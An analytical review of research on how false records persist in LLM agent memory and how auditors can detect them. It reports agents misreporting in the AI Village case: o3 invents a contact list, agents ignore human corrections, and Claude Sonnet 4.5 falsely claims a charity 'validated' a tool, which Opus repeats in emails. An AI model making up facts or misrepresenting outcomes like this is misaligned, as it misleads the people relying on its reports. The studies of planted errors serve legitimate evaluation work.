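In a method called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task records a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. Often the agent learns only that it failed, so it has to guess the cause. If the guess is wrong, the agent follows bad advice on the next attempt, fails again, and may write the same explanation again.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this loop in old logs of a Reflexion agent that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. The agent had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. To find repeated explanations, the researchers defined the Reflection Repetition Rate. For a memory *M* that holds the reflections *r*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, it is

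RRR = |{*r*ᵢ : *i* ≥ 1 and sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some *j* < *i*}| / (|*M*| − 1)

Here sim measures how much text two reflections share in the same order. The formula gives the fraction of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent has written five reflections and three of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 3/4.

Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory frozen when the rate is at least 0.5. Of the 50 tasks on which the agent wrote any reflections, 16 were frozen. In the 121 reflections it wrote on those 16 tasks, the agent never named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

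These numbers support less than the paper claims. A reflection counts as "confabulated" if it leaves out the target object, so "I should have opened the drawer first" would count even if it were the right diagnosis. The researchers also took the correct object from the name of the game file rather than from the task text in the log. If the files and logs were mismatched, correct reflections would appear to be about a different task. The paper doesn't describe a check for this, and zero out of 121 is extreme enough to need one.

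The rate measures repetition, not falsehood. When the researchers reran the 16 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the average rate was 0.53, above the threshold for frozen memory. The rate can also be low when the model repeats a false lesson but rewords it each time. An auditor can calculate the rate from saved text with little computation, but a high value is only a reason to read the reflections.

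To test whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and erased the memory before every attempt. The agent then solved two tasks on the first attempt, instead of needing seven and eight. It still failed the other 14 within its ten attempts, so for those tasks the test gives no evidence that false reflections were the main obstacle.

Even the two successes are hard to interpret. If "one trial" means the very first attempt, memory can't explain the improvement, because the original agent had no reflections on its first attempt either. The results table is also inconsistent. It lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each of the 16 tasks with the original memory, but reports that the original agent solved none of them. If the individual figures are right, the original agent solved 12 of the tasks within ten trials, and the agent without memory solved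 only two. The figures add up to 121, the total number of reflections, so they may count reflections rather than trials.

The researchers also wrote a program that extracts specific failures from the log, such as actions to which the game replied "Nothing happens", and gave the model this list when it wrote its next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. However, the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, which could explain much of the rise. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it did with no memory.

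Dixit and colleagues argue that detailed feedback prevents frozen memory. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems where failed tests show what went wrong, 4 of 23 problems were frozen. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with less specific feedback, 55 of 67 tasks were frozen. This difference fits their argument, but the two sets of tasks also differ in many other ways.

The figures for HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, don't belong in the comparison because they measure different things. The paper reports that 46% of questions were frozen and that the average repetition rate was 0.059, but if 46% of the rates were at least 0.5, the average would be at least 0.23. According to the text, 46% is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly, and 0.059 is how often it corrected a wrong answer between attempts.

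The loop remains plausible because, on one of the frozen programming problems, the agent wrote nearly the same vague diagnosis nine times without identifying the input that broke its code. But the study provides little reliable evidence of how often such records cause failures, and its main model is several years old.

### A rewritten summary keeps the error

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, using the old summary, the last action and the latest observation. The model can correct the old summary when an observation contradicts it, but doesn't always do so.

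*KEEPER* follows two false claims through a single run. One summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. A single observation then showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the location but still described the pot as containing the substance.

In later summaries, the location became wrong again. The claim about the pot persisted through repeated observations of an empty pot. It then became too vague to judge and finally disappeared, but no summary explicitly corrected it. An auditor who checked only the last summary would find no false claim about the pot and might conclude that the agent had learned the truth. An auditor who stopped checking the location after its correction would miss the error's return.

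The researchers picked this run after the fact, and it took place within one task instead of across sessions. The run shows that inherited errors can outlast contrary evidence, but not how often they do. The paper's main experiments compare ways of training a model to write summaries. Some of these methods improved task scores, but the researchers didn't measure whether they also reduced inherited errors.

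### The agent's actions recreate the error

A model can copy a false record only if that record, or text that repeats it, is in its input. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a less direct way for a false record to recur, which they call error reproduction. A false rule changes what the agent does, and a model later infers the same rule from the log of those actions.

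In the invoice example, the agent holds back an invoice for 700, and Dana approves it because nothing is wrong with it. The log now contains a successful task in which the agent asked Dana before paying 700. A model that searches the log for useful lessons could infer that such invoices need her approval, even if it is never given the original record.

Deleting the original record would not remove the log or any rules a model had already derived from it. The auditor would also have to find and delete those rules, and stop the system from learning from the affected logs.

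Wang and colleagues split the chance of error reproduction into three parts. Let *q* be the probability that a model derives a new rule from logs that include a run in which the agent had read a bad rule. Let *α* be the probability that the new rule is then bad, and *η* the probability that the system saves it. The probability that one round of rule-writing adds a bad rule in this way is

*q* × *α* × *η*

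With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 0.18. A developer can lower it by excluding affected logs, improving how the model derives rules, or rejecting bad rules before saving them. The formula does not show that the old rule caused the new one, because the model might have written a bad rule anyway.

The team tested agents on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science tasks called ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted tasks it had not seen. In one comparison, both versions of the agent kept logs of past tasks and could derive rules from them for the current task, but only one saved the rules for later.

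| Model and benchmark | Success with rules discarded | Success with rules saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules helped in all four cases. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout scored about the same with saved rules as without any memory, at 29.3%. But the lower scores with saved rules don't show that errors reproduced. The rules may have been correct but unsuited to the new tasks, or the agent may have done worse because it had more text to read.

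Wang and colleagues come closer to testing error reproduction by comparing rules according to the runs they were derived from. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged than other rules. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks. They don't report group sizes or treat the result as causal.

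A smaller experiment measured the direct effect of bad rules. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 20% with deliberately wrong rules and 40% with useful ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about one task fewer with the wrong rules and about five more with the useful ones. Discarding every rule to avoid the wrong ones would also lose the benefit of the useful ones. In another test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each rule before the agent could save it, which raised success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%.

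### How long an error lasts in memory and in conversation

A wrong answer can persist in the conversation as well as in the memory store. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that invoices over 500 need approval. The assistant may save the claim, and the user may also ask, "Who else can approve invoices over 500?" The user has then repeated the error in the conversation, even if the memory store doesn't contain it.

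In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated an error's effect through memory from its effect through the user's next question. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each and planted a false statement in the assistant's reply at turn 3. Each conversation then continued in four versions, with the error in only the memory, only the conversation that shaped the user's next question, both, or neither. A language model played the user. The effect of memory at a given turn is the error rate when the error was only in the memory, minus the error rate when it was in neither.

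The researchers tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, and kept only the conversations in which the planted error had reached the memory. This left 125 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The results therefore show how long an error lasts once it is in memory, but not how often errors get there.

When the error entered both ways, it appeared in the next ordinary reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for Qwen, and 64 points more often for OLMo. Twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. When the models were asked directly about the false claim, the difference was 94 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo on the first turn after the error, and it fell more slowly than in ordinary replies. An auditor who reads only ordinary conversations may therefore think an error is gone while it is still in memory.

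Errors that entered through memory generally lasted longer than errors that entered through the user's next question. They gradually faded from a store that the model rewrote after every turn, but mostly stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate record.

This doesn't mean that rewriting is better. The error may have faded because the model left it out, as with the pot in *KEEPER*, and true facts may have faded too, but the study tracked only the planted errors. Kwon's word-for-word store had an advantage over the rewriting products because it preserved the doubt they removed.

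The team also tested repairs on Qwen with the rewritten store, making them shortly after the error entered. They measured how much more often answers to direct questions contained the false claim than in the clean version, averaged over the remaining turns.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
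| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Cleaning the memory was the more effective single repair, but it left about 30% of the effect in place because the error was still in the conversation. An auditor would probably do worse, because the researchers could restore the correct memory from a clean version of every conversation, while an auditor has to work out which records are false and how to correct them. The conversations were also short, and the models were small.

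### The contact list that never existed

In 2025, four AI agents spent days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. They were part of the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue long-term goals. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, written by the organisers, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create the file, so it made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

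Memory very probably helped the error persist. The agents ran for about two hours a day, so something had to carry the belief from one day to the next. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky explains that each agent writes its own memory file, shortens it when it gets too long and receives it again at every step. According to the recap, o3 invented many things, including the contact list, and the other agents tended to accept such claims and write them into their memories as facts.

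The most direct statement that a hallucination spread through the agents' memories is tentative, and it concerns signup responses that the agents believed they had lost, not the contact list. On AI Digest's project page, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser tells the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory", but introduces this with "I think". The page also describes the contact list as a hallucination that spread through the agents' memories, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, which the page warns may contain mistakes.

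The agents could also have picked up the error again from outside their memories. The empty file still existed, with a name that suggested a real list, and the agents kept discussing it in the group chat. The organisers' accounts support the view that memory carried the error. But they don't reproduce the memory entries about the list or describe a run without them, so they don't show whether deleting those entries would have stopped the search.

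Tekofsky suggests why human corrections may have had so little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro often blamed software faults when it had clicked in the wrong place, and it recorded each supposed fault. If a person then explained that the software was fine, that explanation was one line in a memory that listed dozens of faults. When the agent shortened the file, it was more likely to keep the more frequent claim. The same may have happened with the contact list, though Tekofsky presents no evidence of this.

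A later case from the same project gives clearer evidence about what was in memory. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a tool the agents built to help people check whether they qualified for benefits. The charity Heifer International declined to use it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. The project's organisers found both the rejection and Sonnet's claim in Opus's memory. Over dozens of emails, Opus went on to write that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

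Opus received both records at every step, so it had the correct information. In Kwon's test, a second source prevented every wrong decision, but that source was an official directory, and the agent only had to decide whether to grant access. Opus had two notes in the same file, neither marked as more reliable, and was trying to promote the tool.

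## Detecting varying errors by repetition and comparison

If a model reads the same transcript three times and gives three different dates for a staff meeting, at least two of the dates are wrong. An auditor can tell this without knowing the true date. An agreement check repeats a step or compares existing records, and flags any differences.

To check a memory write this way, an auditor would:

1. Take the transcript behind the record and hide the existing records, so that the model can't copy them.
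2. Run the write several more times with the same model and instructions.
3. Match up the records from different runs that concern the same fact.
4. Group the matched records by meaning, so that differently worded versions of the same rule count as one claim.
5. Keep a claim that comes back in enough of the runs, and hold back the rest for a closer look.

If a record does not reappear when the run is repeated, withholding it is safer than deleting it, because correct records can also be left out. For example, a model may save an invoice limit in one run and omit it from the next as too minor. A missing record is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than a record with a different amount.

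The check also needs some randomness between runs, and temperature 0 may not provide enough. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system, ran the same 1,540 questions six times at that setting and got between 77.9% and 78.7% right. It attributes the small differences partly to memory writing. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) extracted its records afresh in three runs, also at temperature 0, and scored 30.2%, 30.3% and 30.6%. Individual records may have changed more than these totals. A higher temperature would give the auditor more variation, but correct records would vary more too.

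*Fidelity Before Structure* also found that scores from the same GPT-4o service differed by two to three points between batches run months apart, and traced the difference to the model that answered the questions. An auditor who repeats an old memory write may therefore be using a changed model under the same name.

### Semantic entropy

The idea of grouping repeated outputs by meaning comes from question answering. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it as a way to detect wrong answers. For an input *x*, it is

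SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*)

Here *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning, *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The standard version calculates *P*(*c* | *x*) from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answers. The "discrete" version instead uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it works even if the provider doesn't reveal the word probabilities.

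Suppose an agent runs the same memory write ten times and records the date as 14 May five times, 15 May three times and 21 May twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different dates.

Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together only if each implies the other, which can be too strict. In response to a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the method flagged a correct answer.

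Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five datasets, sampling ten answers per question and changing only the random seed. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer is true. The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent errors, so the AUC for varying errors alone was probably higher. The researchers say the method is not suited to consistent errors, such as misconceptions that a model learned in training.

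These results may not carry over to memory writes, where the model can see its source. Some of the datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them.

A second experiment offers a way to match records across runs, which is the hard part of step 3. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers took 150 claims from them. They had a model turn each claim into questions, asked GPT-4 each question three more times, and compared the answers with the original claim. Regenerating the sentence didn't work well, because the original might be about the person's family and the new one about their job.

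An auditor could likewise turn the invoice record into the question "Above what amount do invoices need Dana's approval?", then give the model the transcript and ask it several times. The answers would be easy to compare, but they would show how reliably the model reads the transcript when asked about the limit. When the model has to pick out the important facts from an hour of conversation to write a memory record, it may make errors that it doesn't make when answering the question.

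### How many errors survive the repeats

Suppose an error returns unchanged with probability *q* each time the auditor repeats the write. If the auditor flags a record whenever any repeat disagrees with it, the check misses the error only when every repeat reproduces it. For *k* independent repeats, the probability of that is

*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*ᵏ

| Chance that the error returns, *q* | Missed after 1 repeat | Missed after 3 repeats | Missed after 10 repeats |
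|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.8% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three repeats are plenty to detect an error that usually changes, but the auditor would need 29 to have less than a 5% chance of missing an error that returns nine times out of ten.

More repeats also produce more false alarms. If a correct record comes back 95% of the time, it has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of being flagged after three repeats and a 40% chance after ten. In a store with 960 correct records, that means about 137 false alarms after three repeats and 385 after ten. The auditor could tolerate one or two disagreements before flagging a record, but would then miss more errors.

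Using an average value of *q* can greatly understate how many errors repetition misses. Suppose half the errors in a store have a *q* of 0.2 and the other half always return, giving them a *q* of 1. Three repeats will miss about 50% of the errors, because they catch nearly all of the first half and none of the second. Using the average *q* of 0.6 would give a miss rate of only 0.6³, or 22%.

### Repeating the check instead of the write

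ConsistencyGate, the system by Zhang and Li, repeats its check of a proposed record but not the write. It saves the record if the average of *K* support ratings, each from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold:

(1/*K*) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) ≥ *τ*

The researchers recommend five ratings and a threshold *τ* of 0.7.

They tested it on three datasets in which half the proposed facts were false. The synthetic dataset has 1,000 correct and 1,000 false facts about five short passages, such as a recipe and a spacecraft log. The other two add pairs of correct and false facts to existing long conversations, with 50 pairs for the LoCoMo collection and 41 for MSC.

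| Model | False share after the gate, synthetic | False share after the gate, LoCoMo | Correct facts kept, LoCoMo | False share after the gate, MSC | Correct facts kept, MSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2% | 34.1% | 58% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | 3.4% | 18.9% | 60% | 26.9% | 93% |
| Llama4-Scout | 14.0% | 29.7% | 52% | 40.0% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 19.0% | 68% | 32.1% | 93% |

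The threshold for Gemma and Scout rose as the store filled up. With the fixed threshold of 0.7, Scout's false share on the synthetic data was only 0.3%.

The gate worked very well on short passages with clear facts but much less well on conversations. With Qwen, it rejected 42% of the correct LoCoMo facts, often because the conversation only implied them or spread the evidence over many turns. If 40 of 1,000 proposed records were false, a gate with that rejection rate would discard about 400 correct records to block at most 40 false ones.

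The conversation tests also helped the gate because the researchers had already put the correct version of every test fact into the store it searched for evidence. In normal use, the false version might arrive first, and the gate could then reject the correction based on it.

Repeating the ratings added little on the synthetic data. Going from one rating to ten cut the false share from 6.9% to 5.6% for Qwen and changed it by half a percentage point or less for the other three models. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the share from 6.9% to 1.2% for Qwen and from 14.3% to 0.3% for Scout. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking the record against its source and using a stricter threshold. Zhang and Li didn't report the effect of extra ratings on the conversation datasets, where the ratings may vary more.

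Averaging five ratings doesn't help when all five are wrong in the same way. A model may approve a plausible but false record every time, especially when the source isn't enough to settle the matter. In one LoCoMo example, the gate gave a perfect score to a false record that Jon and Gina had attended a dance class together, apparently because the store recorded that Gina had gone to one. It gave zero to the correct record that Calvin went to a car show with his dad. Five ratings took 0.26 to 0.36 seconds per record, about five times as long as one.

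### Finding records that contradict each other

An auditor can also look for disagreement among the records in the store. If one record puts the invoice limit at 500 and another at 5,000, at least one is probably false or outdated. Such conflicts can do harm. In *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a store that contained both correct answers and common misconceptions. The model gave false answers 53% of the time, compared with 23% with no memory.

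A store of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs, which is a lot for a language model to check. Memory systems therefore usually shortlist pairs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for less related texts. *FadeMem* (2026) has a language model judge only the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *MEMOIR* (2026) selects pairs that have a similarity of at least 0.85 and wording that suggests a conflict, then asks a judge model about each pair in three different ways. If at least two of the three verdicts are that the newer record replaces the older one, the system retires the older record but keeps a copy, so an auditor can reverse the decision.

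A shortlist like this can miss contradictions. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the similarity of 98 labelled pairs of facts. Contradictions averaged 0.812 and restatements 0.800, so similarity barely distinguished the two. Some contradictions scored as low as 0.53. The average contradiction in Yadav's set would have fallen below *MEMOIR*'s threshold and not reached the judge, although the two systems may use different embedding models.

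Lowering the similarity threshold finds more contradictions but also brings in more pairs that don't conflict. Even very similar records can both be true. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of two statements about how strongly the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits the proteins EGFR and HER2. The statements have nearly identical embeddings and different numbers, but they don't conflict because each concerns a different protein.

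Yadav instead splits each record into a subject, a relation and a value, then compares records that share the first two. "Invoice approval, limit, 500" and "invoice approval, limit, 5,000" would match however the original sentences were worded. In four tests with facts that changed over time, this method answered 95–100% of questions correctly, compared with 20–47% for ordinary similarity search. The test sentences were identical except for the changed value, which made them easier to split than ordinary conversation would be.

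The method also treats the newer value as correct. If the false limit of 500 arrived after the true limit of 5,000, the method would retire the true record. An auditor can use the method to find conflicts but should check the source before deciding which record to keep.

The best direct test of contradiction search comes from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*. They planted 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure and fed the text to their own system, which compares each new record with the most similar records in the store. It detected 33 of the errors (66%), while six other memory systems detected between 2% and 14%. The comparison is uneven because their system ran on a newer Qwen model while the others ran on GPT-4o, and most of the others weren't designed to look for conflicts. The paper also doesn't report how often the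 system wrongly flagged correct statements.

Zhao and colleagues traced about 60% of the misses to contradictions between records that weren't near neighbours, so the system never compared them. In the other 40% or so, it compared the records but accepted a wrong number because it was plausible. A better shortlist of records to compare would help only with the first group.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use simple word rules that look for negation, yes and no, and pairs of opposites. These rules could detect the conflict between "Dana must approve" and "Dana must not approve", but not between 500 and 5,000. Neither word rules nor matching records by subject would reliably connect a record about cycling to work with one about a broken leg, the sort of conflict that Chao and colleagues tested.

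Two records can disagree without either being wrong. *SubtleMemory* (2026) separates contradictory records from ones that differ only because they apply at different times or in different contexts, but this distinction is hard to draw even in its own examples. It classifies two descriptions of the novel *The Fault in Our Stars*, one as young adult and the other as realistic fiction, as an unresolved contradiction. A book can be both, since the first label describes its intended readers and the second its content.

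### Audit results also vary

The checking model can miss an error in one run and catch it in the next. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines. The team ran this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines. They then reviewed every claim the checker had flagged as contradicting the guidelines, and a doctor confirmed 59 distinct errors.

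A single run caught 35.6–41.2% of these errors on average, depending on the search method. Three runs together caught 71–80%. Only about 12% of the errors caught with a given search method turned up in all three runs, so an auditor who acted only on errors flagged in every run would have missed most of them.

The gain is close to what independent runs would produce. If each run catches 38% of the errors, three runs should catch 1 − 0.62³, or 76%. But GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer in each run, so some errors may not have been there to find every time. The measured variation therefore comes from the whole process, not just the checker. The percentages also overestimate the share of all errors caught, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged.

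Combining runs also combines their false alarms, and only 45–51% of the flags were correct before combining. Of the claims that at least one of the four search methods flagged, 37% were errors. Requiring three of the four methods to agree raised this to 51% but caught only 64% of the 59 errors. For a first search, an auditor would do better to pool the flags and review them than to delete records based on a single flag.

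Single runs can also mislead researchers who compare memory systems. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that one system's score ranged from 0.45 to 0.90 between runs, so it reports averages with their spread. Spencer repeated every test three times after finding that single runs had hidden whole classes of defect during development. Spencer mentions this only briefly and gives no count, but it fits the cardiology results.

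Spencer also compared the audits of stored facts with the agents' later answers. The agents answered 24.2% of questions wrongly when an audit had marked the underlying fact as distorted or missing, compared with 1.6% when it had marked the fact as correct. This suggests that the audits found defects that affected the agents' answers. However, the same model audited the stores and judged the answers, so mistakes common to both tasks could exaggerate the link.

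To see how much the results depended on that judge, Spencer had DeepSeek v3.2 reassess 8,985 answers that Claude Sonnet 5 had already judged. The two agreed on 87.9%. In 1,029 of the 1,083 disagreements, DeepSeek rejected an answer Sonnet had accepted. Repeated runs of either judge would probably not have revealed this consistent difference in strictness.

The choice of judge even reversed one result. After nine weeks of history, with Sonnet as judge, Spencer's layered memory system scored 93.2%, against 88.9% for giving the agent the full history. The full history scored higher when DeepSeek was the judge, with 272 of 324 answers marked correct, against 260 for the layered system.

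## Why repetition does not show that a record is true

The invoice limit of 500 appears in the office assistant's original record and in six later session summaries. Someone reading the store might take those seven appearances as good evidence that the limit is real. Their reasoning would be:

1. The claim appears in many sessions.
2. Each appearance is independent evidence for it.
3. False claims rarely repeat by chance.
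4. So the claim is probably true.

An auditor can count how often a claim appears, but concluding from the count that the claim is probably true assumes that the appearances are independent and that false claims rarely repeat. Both assumptions can be wrong. A copied record isn't independent of the original, and a model can make the same mistake every time even if it never sees its earlier records.

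### When later records are copies

Bayes' rule shows how much independence matters. Suppose an auditor who has read only the first record thinks it has a 0.8 probability of being true. Suppose also that a later session restates a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. The odds start at 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and each independent restatement multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3. After five restatements, the odds are

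4 × 3⁵ = 972 to 1

which is a probability of about 99.9%.

Now suppose the later sessions only copy the first record. A false record is as likely to be copied as a true one, so each copy multiplies the odds that the record is true by 1. The probability that it is true stays at 0.8 however many copies there are.

An auditor usually doesn't know whether the later sessions copied the claim. The table gives the probability that the claim is true for different chances of copying, assuming that either all the later sessions copied it or none did.

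| Chance that later sessions copy | After 1 restatement | After 5 restatements | After 20 restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| 50% | 85% | 86% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a 10% chance of copying, the record is less likely to be true after 20 restatements than after five. Independent sessions that each restate a true claim 90% of the time would all restate it across 20 sessions only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so such a long unbroken run suggests copying.

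An auditor should therefore count separate origins instead of records. If provenance traces all seven appearances of the invoice limit to one chat, they amount to one piece of evidence. But provenance can miss indirect routes, such as the agent's own message to Dana, which put the limit back into a transcript. Two remarks by the user in separate chats are better evidence than one remark and a copy of it, but they aren't fully independent, because the user may hold the same mistaken belief both times.

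### When a model repeats its own mistake

If the auditor hides the existing records and reruns the write, the model can't copy them. Repetition is still weak evidence that a record is true if the model tends to make the same mistake each time. The measurements again come mostly from question answering, so they may not apply to memory writes.

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on stable and varying errors from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, all from 2024. They counted an error as stable only if all 15 samples matched the model's wrong default answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ.

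| Detector | AUC for stable errors | AUC for varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal states, tested on a new dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

An AUC of 0.36 means that stable errors generally looked more trustworthy than correct answers. Like the gap that Darshan and colleagues found, the semantic entropy result is partly circular, because the team had selected these errors for agreement. The probe avoids this problem because it doesn't compare samples, but its AUC was still 0.08 to 0.18 lower for stable errors.

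Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

More recent models also repeat many of their mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions in several altered forms, such as with the options reordered or the text translated. They scored agreement among the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as high consistency. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases every version of the question got the same wrong answer.

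High consistency was still some evidence that an answer was correct, because 93% of correct answers were highly consistent, compared with 60% of incorrect ones. It therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 0.93/0.60, or 1.5. This raises a starting probability of 80% to 86%, well below the 99.9% in the Bayesian example. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 23,170 results came from only 800 questions, and a few difficult ones may account for many of the errors.

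Agreement between repeated answers can be a weaker sign of accuracy on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which gpt-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of this agreement came from the layout of the question. When Ding shuffled the four options in a smaller test, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of questions. An auditor who always reruns a memory write with an identical prompt could mistake an effect of the prompt for confirmation of the record.

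Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this seems to make their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so nothing else about the model changed. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

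*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give answer *a*. If a model is wrong six times, giving one answer four times and two others once each, *C* is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average of *C* in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the share of problems they got mostly wrong fell by a factor of 2.7. A reasoning model may therefore leave fewer false records in a store, but each one is more likely to pass an agreement check.

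Renze's (2026) *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* examines a case closer to memory records, 366 first-person entries about her own life drafted mainly with ChatGPT for a book. The audit identified nine supposedly false claims, each repeated in two to five entries. They included children she doesn't have and a car crash in adulthood, although her real accident happened in her teens. Renze then confirmed that one of the nine, about her education, was true.

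The counts are upper limits, because an AI auditor labelled the entries and a keyword search counted the claims. ChatGPT wrote entries in long conversations, so it may have copied some claims from one entry to another. The case shows that specific, plausible falsehoods can recur in writing about a person, but not whether the model made each mistake independently.

### Asking a different model

Stable errors may be specific to one model, in which case a different model should expose them. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made stable errors.

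That figure probably overstates the value of checking with a second model. The Llama model is five times larger, so it may have known more of the answers. The definition is also strict, because one differing sample from Llama would exclude a question from the 9.6%. The team doesn't report how much overlap would occur by chance.

Tan and colleagues used the idea to improve their probe. A probe is a small neural network that learns to recognise errors from a language model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. An ordinary probe uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In the cross-model version, a second model also reads the question and the answer, and another probe scores its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

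score = (1 − *λ*) × *s*₁ + *λ* × *s*₂

Here *s*₁ comes from the model that wrote the answer and *s*₂ from the second model. The team chose the weight *λ* that worked best on a separate set of examples.

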